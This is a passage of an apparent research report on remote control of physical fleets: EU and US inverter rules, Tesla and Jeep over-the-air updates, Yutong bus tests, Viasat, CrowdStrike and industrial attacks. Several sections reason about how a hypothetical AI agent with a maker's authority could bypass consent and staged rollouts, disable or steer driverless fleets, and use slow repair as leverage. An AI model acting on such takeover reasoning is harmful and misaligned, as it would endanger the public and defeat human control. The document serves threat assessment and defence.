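The European Union has acted mainly by restricting its funding. In April 2026 the European Commission adopted guidance that denies EU funding to solar, wind and storage projects with inverters from high-risk countries. ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters* (2026) lists these as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The restriction also covers the converters in large battery systems and, according to CMS's *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, suppliers ultimately controlled by owners in those countries. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission needed no new law because existing rules let it attach security conditions to its funding.

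Projects already well advanced could still qualify if their backers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted them for a decision before 1 November, a spokesperson says in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had refused.

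The restriction could affect more than a fifth of new European solar capacity, according to Abnett and colleagues. Companies and investors warned in July that projects in countries dependent on public money might slow down or stop (Lefkowitz and Abnett, *EU curbs on Chinese components risk halting renewables rollout in poorer countries*). The companies have an interest in cheap equipment, but their warning is plausible because poorer countries have fewer other sources of finance.

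The EU is still deciding how widely to restrict solar suppliers. A September draft would have targeted individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). In October, an expert group advising the Commission recommended restricting parts and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers*, 2026). That would cover household equipment that rarely depends on EU grants.

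The United States chose a broader rule. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic equipment before it goes on sale, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made inverters. The rule covers makers of any nationality, but the defence and homeland security departments can grant exceptions. In the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the government argues that remote connections could let foreign firms turn inverters off, collect data or help their governments gain access. The notice does not describe an actual attack.

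In August the FCC narrowed the rule to inverters that work alongside the public grid and have, or can accept, a component for remote communication. It dropped units that cannot connect to the grid, because their failure would have only local effects. It also exempted some foreign-made units that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit.

China objects to the American approach. Its embassy in Washington opposes the "overstretching of the concept of national security", as quoted in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Some people in the solar industry doubt that the approach helps. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) argues that attackers use the weakest way in, and that an inverter's country of origin hardly matters once they are inside a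 plant's control systems. It recommends better intrusion detection, reliable logs and more information sharing instead.

That objection is especially strong for an AI agent. A ban on Chinese equipment addresses the fear that a government might give orders to a maker. An AI agent that took over the servers of an American or European maker could misuse its equipment in the same way, and the 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar sites shows that outsiders can also reach renewable energy equipment. Security requirements for all remote access would cover more of these cases. Several American standards and guides for inverters already exist, but SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, says the country still lacks a common framework.

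The restrictions also do little about equipment already on roofs. *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) notes that the American rule exempts installed units and lets shops keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. Makers may still send those inverters software updates that protect consumers. Blocking the updates would leave known flaws unfixed, so regulators have to keep open an update channel that they fear someone might abuse.

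## Vehicle recalls and faults delivered over the air

Carmakers can send over-the-air updates to cars, which are heavier than inverters and can move. These updates are unusually well documented because American law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the regulator and count the vehicles they repair. Public filings describe a deliberate change to about two million cars and an accidental one that caused some cars to lose power on the road.

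### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is still responsible for the car and must keep watching the road. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles.

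The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), about half of them lacked sufficient data, were another driver's fault or were unrelated to the problem. In 211 of the other 467, a Tesla hit something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to react. In 145 the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. At least 13 crashes were fatal and seemed to involve misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

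Tesla disagreed with this analysis but agreed to a recall in December 2023 to settle the investigation. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall covered 2,031,220 vehicles, the oldest built in 2012. The whole remedy was an over-the-air update, so no owner had to visit a workshop.

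The update had five parts, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla. Model 3 and Model Y cars now show larger warnings, higher on the screen. The software monitors drivers more closely just after they start Autopilot, and more strictly as they approach traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Drivers lose Autopilot for a week if the system has forced them out of it three or five times, depending on whether it can use a cabin camera. The last part is an optional setting that also switches off cruise control when a driver accidentally overrides the steering, so the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

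The week-long suspension shows how much authority the maker retains. Years after selling the cars, Tesla could make them apply a new standard to their drivers and withhold a function from those who failed it. This is directed control because Tesla set a rule for the cars to follow, but it is mild because nobody at the company was steering them.

Tesla sent the update to some cars before others. By the end of March 2024, less than four months after the rollout began, it had updated 1,821,966 cars, or 90 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The share reached 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, leaving almost 24,000 cars without the update. Tesla chose the pace, so these figures don't show how quickly it could have updated every car.

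### The inquiry into the recall

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had identified 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, in the same three categories as before. Its engineers had also tested the new software with the interior camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began. Owners had to turn on the optional setting in a menu and could turn it off, even while driving.

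Twenty crashes among about 1.8 million cars are weak evidence that the update failed, because the update may have prevented others. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles the cars had driven each week with and without the update. In a later notice, NHTSA (2024) gave the company until 28 August 2024 to finish answering.

According to the letter to Tesla, after delivering the remedy the company changed how sensitively the cars monitor drivers who have just started Autopilot, and released updates outside the recall that dealt with some of the same types of crash. A carmaker with an update channel can revise a safety measure after announcing it, and outsiders may find out what changed only by testing the cars or asking the company. If someone misused such a channel to stop two million cars, everyone would know within hours, but a change that made the cars slightly worse at keeping drivers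 attentive might take months of crash reports to detect.

Updates can also affect how a car handles. Quartz (2026) reports that Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025 because a power steering fault could make them hard to steer. Tesla fixed the fault with a remote update.

Some cars also move on command without any new software. Many Tesla owners can use a phone app to drive their car a short distance in a car park or on private property. NHTSA investigated nearly 2.6 million cars with this feature and closed the case in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). The agency had reports of about 100 crashes but no injuries, mainly because the cars were moving slowly. The feature makes moving cars remotely routine for a very large fleet, but in its present form it gives little physical power. If software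 alone limits speed and distance, whoever controls the software could presumably raise those limits.

### A hacked Jeep and a faulty update

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee on an American highway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it. Within days, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The cars could not receive the fix over the air, so the company mailed USB sticks to owners or had dealers install the new software.

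The recall figure is the number of vehicles that needed a correction. The researchers took control of one car, after long preparation, and nobody showed that they could have controlled thousands at once. The case proved that outsiders could influence a moving car from far away, and it probably did more than any other to make carmakers take the danger seriously.

Ten years later, on 10 October 2025, Jeep itself sent out a faulty software update for the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Drivers who installed it reported error messages and sudden losses of power on the road, and some cars had to be towed to a dealer.

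The maker's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), lists 24,238 potentially affected American vehicles. *Jeep High Voltage Recall #2025571* (2025) adds 1,707 in Canada. The update was for the telematics module, which connects the car to the mobile network. Afterwards, incomplete communication between this module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor restart. If that happened on the road, the car could lose power without warning.

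Nobody has published how many cars lost power. By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, which would be just under 1 percent of the American vehicles, but many drivers with the problem may not have complained. The company knew of no accidents or injuries.

The trade publication WardsAuto reports that on Saturday a Jeep representative used an owners' forum to warn people against installing the update. That evening Jeep began restoring the previous software, according to Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The temporary fix took about a day. It could reach a car only if the car was switched on and had good mobile coverage, which was a problem for anyone stranded in a remote place.

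A permanent repair took far longer. The company declared a safety defect on 16 October, and a week later it told dealers to stop selling affected cars and that it had no final remedy yet, according to FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025). It mailed interim letters to owners on 20 November. A later listing of the recall, *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), still describes the final remedy as under development.

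A fault like this would give an attacker dangerous physical force, since a car that loses power in fast traffic can kill, but little control. An attacker who sent it out deliberately couldn't have chosen which cars stopped or when. The quick recovery depended on Jeep still controlling its own servers. An intruder could have delayed it considerably by locking the company out or sending an update that cut the cars off from the network.

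### The Norwegian tests of Yutong buses

In both American cases the maker used its own channel openly. The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter wanted to know what a maker could do to buses that a city depends on, so it tested two electric buses inside a mountain to shield them from outside signals. It published the results in October 2025. One bus was new and made by the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

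Unlike the Dutch bus, the Chinese bus could receive updates over the air, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Its manufacturer, Yutong, also had access over the mobile network to the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or put it out of service. Ruter also said that nobody could drive the buses remotely, according to Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). The cameras had no internet connection, which removed the concern that someone could use them to spy on passengers.

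Yutong called remote control or deactivation technically impossible. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), the company said that no physical link connects the bus's communication unit to its steering, brakes or propulsion. It added that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort functions, screens and diagnostic software. In a statement quoted in Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, Yutong also said that worried customers could remove the SIM card and the bus would still run normally.

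Much of this reply concerns steering and braking, which Ruter had never said Yutong could control. They disagree about the power supply, and losing power would stop a bus even if its brakes worked perfectly. Ruter had examined an actual bus, so its finding deserves more weight than the maker's assurance, although it described the shutdown as a theoretical possibility and knew of no real case. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reports that a British inquiry concluded in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible but had no evidence that anyone had done it.

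The test gives much less support to the idea that Chinese buses are especially dangerous. Nahverkehrspraxis, a German trade magazine, argues that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus that also has online functions. That criticism is fair, though it does not affect what Ruter found in the Yutong. The Danish operator Movia said that the Norwegian advisers who presented the findings saw a problem for all vehicles with such electronics. A review that Movia published in September 2026 found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). But the reviewers, from the consulting firm EY, relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses.

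Ruter's experts also learned of security flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed the flaws. A shared platform deserves more attention than it got in the headlines, because an intruder in it might reach several makers' fleets at once.

Losing every Yutong bus would be a serious nuisance in Oslo and a minor one in England as a whole. Ruter has around 300 of them, by a Norwegian newspaper's count, and Movia has 262. England has about 600 among some 30,000 buses, or 2 percent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). RSIS argues that an attacker might not need to stop any buses, because the threat of paralysing a country's transport could be enough to make its government give way. That argument is stronger for a fleet that carries most of a city's passengers than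 for one that operators can replace or disconnect.

For now, Ruter can disconnect the Yutong bus fairly easily by blocking the only route from the outside world to its critical functions. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals so that its staff can examine updates before they reach a bus. In England and Singapore, staff avoid the problem by updating the buses on site. Ruter warns that the next generation of buses will be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely linked.

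### What limits a carmaker's channel

Most safeguards on a carmaker's update channel work well against outsiders but poorly against anyone who already has the company's authority. Code signing, for example, could not have stopped the faulty Jeep update, because it came from the carmaker.

Many vehicles separate the systems that connect to the internet from those that control driving. A gateway between them passes only certain messages, so a break-in through the entertainment screen should not reach the brakes. Yutong's defence rests on this separation. The Jeep fault shows why full separation is hard to achieve, since an update to the communication module disrupted the processor that controlled the drive. A component can disrupt another that it has no authority to command by failing to communicate in the way the other was designed for.

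A staged rollout would have limited the Jeep fault if the company had started with a few hundred cars and waited over the weekend. Owner consent is a weaker safeguard. Jeep owners had to tap a message on the screen to accept Friday's update, but Saturday's correction installed without their approval, which shows that Jeep could update the cars without consent and had chosen to ask for it on Friday. Most people also accept updates without knowing what is in them, so consent mainly slows a release down.

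Many cars install updates only while parked, so that their computers do not restart while the car is moving. A faulty update can still cause a failure on a later drive, as it did in the Jeeps, which installed their update without trouble and lost power afterward.

The driver's own controls are the best protection on the list, because in most cars software cannot disable them. The steering wheel is mechanically linked to the wheels, and the brake pedal can still work the brakes if the electronics fail, though the driver may have to push harder. A driver who loses power can therefore usually steer to the side of the road and stop, which may be why the Jeep fault led to no known crashes. However, a sudden failure at high speed may leave too little time to react, and a few models, such as Tesla's Cybertruck, have no mechanical steering link.

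An AI agent with a carmaker's authority could probably get around owner consent and staged rollouts. It would have more trouble with physically separated systems or a driver who brakes. With ordinary cars, the most realistic option would be to disable many of them, which would block roads and keep people from getting to work or hospital. Directing the cars to chosen places would be much harder with people driving them.

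### Driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have no human driver who could take over. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), they have no permanent steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. Passengers can ask the car to stop if it behaves strangely, but they cannot drive it themselves.

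Separating systems also offers less protection in these vehicles. The maker of an ordinary car can keep most updates away from the steering and brakes, but a driverless taxi's main software operates them, and the company has to keep improving it. An internal barrier therefore can't keep a bad update to that software from affecting the steering and brakes.

Requiring the owner's consent also gives much less protection, because the company that writes the software often owns and runs the taxis, leaving no outside owner to refuse an update or, like Ruter, hold it back for inspection. Other limits still apply, because taxis regularly return to depots, where they can install software while parked, and an operator that monitors every vehicle can easily try an update on a few first. Code signing works as it does in other cars.

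An intruder could also direct where a driverless fleet goes, which ordinary cars do not allow, because the vehicles already follow instructions about where to drive. Someone with the operator's authority could in principle send many of them to the same bridge. The vehicles would still need charging, and people could tow them or block their path, so control over an empty taxi would probably last hours rather than weeks.

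These fleets are still small. NHTSA's estimate for the Cybercab is 1,000 vehicles, and CBT News reports that the inquiry the regulator opened into Waymo in November 2026 covers 2,895. NHTSA is again checking whether a remote remedy was good enough, this time a software fix for driverless taxis that had broken the rules around school buses. Together the two fleets have fewer than 4,000 vehicles, compared with two million in the Autopilot recall. A hijacker could cause chaos in a few American cities but would have little effect elsewhere. That will change if driverless vehicles come to carry a large share of passengers and freight, because the vehicles a hijacker could direct would then also be widespread.

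### Rules in force in 2026

The main international standards for connected vehicles are two United Nations regulations, Regulation 156 on software updates and Regulation 155 on cybersecurity more broadly. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must show an approval authority that it manages the risk of attack from a vehicle's design until long after its sale, including risks from its suppliers. It must also watch for attacks on its vehicles, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year.

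The European Union applies both regulations, and Britain has recently added them to its domestic law. They help most against careless manufacturers. Authorities check a company's procedures and a sample of its vehicles, but they do not read every line of every update. A change that affects approved characteristics may need new approval before release. Yutong says its update system is certified under Regulation 156, but the certification did not settle the dispute over what the company could do to a bus.

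Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, as Tesla did for the Cybercab, and do not need government approval before sale. If a defect appears, NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall. With Autopilot, the agency obtained a change to two million cars without having to prove its case in court, but only after more than two years of investigation and many deaths.

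In January 2025, the US Commerce Department adopted a separate rule on who may supply software for connected cars, because it feared that China or Russia could use the cars to spy on Americans or interfere with traffic. From model year 2027, whose first cars went on sale during 2026, the rule bans Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and for connecting a car to outside networks. It also restricts the communication hardware from model year 2030. Companies with close ties to either country may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there, unless the department grants an exception.

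The rule reduces the number of foreign companies that could receive an order from a hostile government. Like the restrictions on inverters, it would do little against an intruder, human or AI, who gained the authority of an American maker. It covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it excludes city buses like the one Ruter tested.

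## The Viasat attack and the CrowdStrike failure

In February 2022 intruders gained the same control that Viasat had over a fleet of satellite modems, and disabled tens of thousands of them. Modems are much less dangerous than cars. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike, which had not been attacked, crashed millions of its customers' computers with a faulty update. In both cases, many of the devices could no longer receive a correction over the network.

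### Viasat's modems

The American company Viasat sells internet access across Europe through the KA-SAT satellite. Each customer has a modem, which network staff manage from a central system. On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers inside the management network disabled large numbers of modems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), most of the active modems in Ukraine went offline. Many more dropped out across Europe within about 45 minutes.

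The attack left the modems unable to join the network, but it did not damage their electronics or the satellite, and a factory reset would restore the modems. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process or altered the modems' software. Code signing, which does not cover ordinary commands, would therefore have been little help.

CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated research centre, reports that on 10 May 2022 Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack, and that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that American and EU officials think the attackers wanted to make it harder for Ukraine's government and military to communicate. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands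 elsewhere. If the officials are right, most of the affected customers were bystanders, and the attackers either could not confine the damage to Ukraine or did not try.

### The wind turbines that lost their link

One bystander, the German wind turbine manufacturer Enercon, lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines in central Europe. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) gives their total capacity as 11 gigawatts, about as much as ten large nuclear reactors, though wind turbines seldom run at full power.

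The turbines did not stop, so the Reuters headline is misleading. Enercon said in a statement carried by the trade site EVWIND that the turbines were still producing electricity in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. According to Power Technology, Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the network operators had other means of communication. The main danger was that service staff might miss a fault or be unable to respond to one remotely. The attack also made it harder for an intruder to control the turbines, because it closed a route through which the intruder might have sent them commands.

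Reconnecting the turbines took much longer than disconnecting them. Modern Power Systems reports that Enercon had to replace damaged hardware at the turbines, though some wind farms switched to mobile networks instead. Just over half of the turbines were back online by 22 March, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. The share had passed 95 percent by 19 April, almost eight weeks after the attack (EVWIND's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*). Enercon's service teams, working around the clock, had reconnected 1,217 wind farms by then, an average of about 22 a day.

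Viasat repaired some modems by sending them new software. It decided that replacing many others would be quickest, and it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems by the end of March.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company often sends Falcon small files that describe new attack methods. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a file with an undetected error, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file had reached about 8.5 million devices by then.

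CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for new versions of the Falcon program, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the small files, which the company wanted to deliver quickly and regarded as data rather than code, although bad data can also crash a program.

The new file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had existed since February, but earlier files and tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never looked there. The company had released several such files without trouble and relied partly on that record when it released the one that failed.

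### Flights, hospitals and other services

The failure affected less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft says the disruption was wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut down, according to Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. The airlines could hardly operate without the computers that handle their passengers and crews, even though nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The outage also took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and shops, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

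The best measurements of the CrowdStrike failure's effects concern American hospitals. Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks, so they had a record of normal activity for comparison. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as medical records, scans and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

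These figures come from outside the hospitals, so they cannot show whether staff worked around a failed service or whether any patient was harmed. The timing leaves little doubt about the cause, because one of the two scanning methods normally detected about six failures a day and detected 128 on 19 July.

The CrowdStrike outage shows better than any botnet of cameras how much someone could affect the physical world through computers. It stopped aircraft and factory lines even though nobody sent a command to either. But nobody chose which airlines or hospitals it would affect, and it didn't make any machine do something new.

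### Why people had to visit the machines

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, often before they could download the correction. Tully and colleagues write that repairing them required direct manual access to each computer, which took many organisations hours or days.

The experience of ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, suggests that this is a little too strong. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) counts 8,647 crashes among the group's roughly 14,500 devices. A restart fixed most of them once the corrected file was available, and the hospitals asked staff to restart their computers twice. Technicians had to work on 729 devices by hand. The group recovered most devices within 24 hours and kept its patient records system running throughout.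 It was partly lucky, because the faulty file arrived just after midnight local time, when many of the servers that deliver those records were not in use.

If the same share of machines had needed a technician everywhere, the worldwide total would have been about 700,000. At half an hour each, the repairs would have taken about 44,000 people a day. One hospital group is a weak basis for a global estimate, but the result fits a recovery that took days rather than months. About 99 percent of the affected software was back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). The number online normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

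Companies restored millions of computers after the CrowdStrike failure faster than Enercon reconnected 5,800 turbines after the Viasat attack. Most of the computers were in buildings with people who could restart them, and they needed no new parts. The turbines were spread over more than a thousand sites, and many needed new hardware. The time needed to repair a disabled fleet depends less on the number of devices than on how many people can reach them and whether spare parts are in stock. Jeep's correction in 2025 was quick because its cars could still connect to the company's servers.

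### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now releases its small files in stages, starting with a test group, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also corrected the mismatch and added checks that stop the program from trying to read data that isn't there.

According to *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025), security companies in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft is also helping them move their products out of the Windows kernel, so that a fault in one is less likely to crash the computer. Maldonado (2026), in *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus*, gives dates in 2027 for moving CrowdStrike's Falcon and Microsoft's own Defender.

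Another new feature, quick machine recovery, lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that cannot start normally. It could have saved technicians many visits in 2024. But Microsoft leaves it off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows, which businesses like CrowdStrike's customers mostly use. Their administrators must turn it on before the next failure for it to help. A separate feature that returns a computer to an earlier state came out in 2026, but administrators could not yet start it remotely, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026). Remote repair also creates another central channel that Microsoft has to protect from intruders.

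In November 2026 Microsoft 365, Microsoft's package of online office services, failed around the world. Ticong (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause*, reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a months-old Windows defect, which a staged rollout would probably have missed, and to failures in recovery. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that software updated four months earlier had interacted with a newer update and a change in network traffic, according to IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026). Smith ruled out both AI and a cyberattack as the cause.

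Smith does expect AI to make such outages more likely. AI tools now find flaws in code so quickly that companies are rushing to fix them before attackers can exploit them, which Smith says leaves less time for testing (Silverman, 2026, *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months*). Smith has some interest in blaming a general trend just after a failure at Microsoft, but the argument is sound, because rushing also shortens the waits between the stages of a rollout.

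### Whether slow repair would help an AI agent

Hans de Vries of the EU's cybersecurity agency called the CrowdStrike outage "an interesting lesson for the bad guys", as quoted by SC Media UK, because a single mechanism had set off the whole disruption. An AI agent could learn the same lesson, but it would be a lesson in stopping things. The Viasat attackers could send commands to the modems, but a modem cannot move anything. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident and gave nobody control. Someone who deliberately took over the company's channel might be able to do more than crash computers, since Falcon can block programs on the machines it protects.

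Slow repair would help an AI agent that wanted to cause disruption or delay. The agent would need the company's authority for only an hour or so, because the damage would outlast its access. Technicians and spare parts are limited. Enercon needed almost eight weeks for repairs even though its suppliers, roads and power supply were all working, and it would have needed longer if other companies had been competing for the same modems. People busy with repairs would also have less time to look for the agent.

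A similar outage would hurt an agent that needed the same infrastructure to keep running. AI systems run in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling and replacement parts. An agent without robots could not drive to a wind farm or replace a modem, so each thing it broke would make it more dependent on human technicians. Those technicians would decide what to repair first, and they could leave the agent's servers switched off.

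An agent might try to spare the systems it depends on. CrowdStrike's faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, and most large AI systems run on Linux. But the power companies and parts suppliers that data centres rely on also use Windows. Few people could have predicted that the Viasat attack, during the invasion of Ukraine, would cut off wind turbines in Germany, and a careful agent would have to expect similar unexpected effects in its own supply chain.

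For now, slow repair probably hurts an AI agent that wants lasting control more than it helps. Disabling a fleet can give the agent time or a threat to bargain with, but not a working fleet. The threat is less credible if carrying it out might shut down the agent too. Automating repairs could weaken this restraint. After the November outage, Microsoft set a goal of recovering from future failures within an hour, partly by using AI agents to speed up diagnosis, according to a memo described in IT之家's *微软总裁史密斯警告：AI让漏洞发现更快，开发者仓促打补丁或引发更多宕机* (2026). But diagnosis is easier to automate than physical repair, and a technician still has to replace a damaged modem inside a wind turbine.

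## Intrusions into power, water and industrial plants

The wind turbines that lost their satellite link in 2022 kept running because nobody had interfered with the computers that control them. In a few other cases, intruders got into operational technology, and people lost power, heat or water pressure. These cases are the most direct evidence of what an outsider can do to heavy machinery remotely.

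### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. The centrifuges separated uranium by spinning very fast, and Stuxnet sometimes changed their speed enough to damage them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. This is the clearest public example of intruders gaining directed control over industrial equipment, because the attackers manipulated the machines for months and the staff did not know why the centrifuges kept failing.

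The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran did not publish its losses, so the estimate relies on international inspectors' counts, and some of the machines may have broken for ordinary reasons. Iran lost equipment and time to Stuxnet, but it installed replacements within months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

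Stuxnet took a very large effort for such a temporary result. The security company Symantec estimated that it needed five to ten core developers for about six months, not counting testers and managers. The developers probably also needed a replica of the plant's equipment for testing, and they had to know how Iran had arranged its centrifuges, which was secret. The plant's controllers had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software inside. Most reporting attributes the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it.

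Symantec counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet by September 2010. Stuxnet had physical effects at only one plant because it acted only on equipment that matched its target. The number of infections is therefore a very poor guide to the extent of those effects.

### The Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT, the American government team that helped investigate. The outages lasted up to about six hours. The three attacks began within half an hour of one another, which suggests a well-coordinated team. Investigators from the North American power industry and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, concluded that the intruders had spent at least six months preparing inside the companies' networks.

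A second attack came just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a transmission substation north of Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for roughly an hour, until staff restored the supply by hand. This time the attackers had written software that could operate substation equipment automatically. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that they had also meant to disable protective devices, so that equipment might be damaged when staff switched the power back on. That part of the attack failed, apparently because of mistakes in the software. The second attack was technically more ambitious than the first, but the outage was much shorter.

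In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence with a series of hacking campaigns that included both blackouts.

### Triton and the Lviv heating outage

Many dangerous plants have separate safety controllers that shut the process down if the pressure or temperature becomes unsafe. In 2017 intruders tried to install their own software, known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, once in June and again in August. Nobody was hurt. Public accounts are clearer about what caused the shutdowns than about how long they affected production.

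The shutdowns were probably accidents. They alerted the staff, whereas quietly disabling the safety system would have left the plant unprotected against an explosion or a release of toxic gas. According to the security company FireEye, the group behind Triton spent almost a year in its target's networks before it reached the safety system. In 2022 the U.S. Justice Department published charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute.

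In January 2024, intruders interfered with controllers at a municipal heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, causing them to give false measurements and disrupt the heating system. Dragos reported that more than 600 apartment buildings had no heating for almost two days in freezing weather while the company repaired the damage. The intruders had probably first entered the network nine months earlier, in April 2023. Dragos did not say who they were.

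### The December 2025 attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked numerous Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Paganini (2026) reports in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* that the attack came during severe weather but interrupted neither electricity generation nor heating. The wind and solar farms lost communication with the grid operator, and security software at the heating plant blocked a program meant to destroy data.

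The attack reached more than 30 renewable energy sites in one day, about the same as the number of substations that intruders disconnected in Ukraine in 2015. CERT Polska describes a typical layout for these sites, which probably let the attackers reuse much of their work from site to site. But they seem to have aimed to break equipment, and they gained no lasting control over what the sites produced.

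The first account of the attack left out a second heat and power plant that intruders also attacked in December 2025. CERT Polska (2026) disclosed this in August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months. Poland publishes detailed reports, yet a serious intrusion there stayed out of the public record for about seven months, so any list of industrial attacks is probably incomplete.

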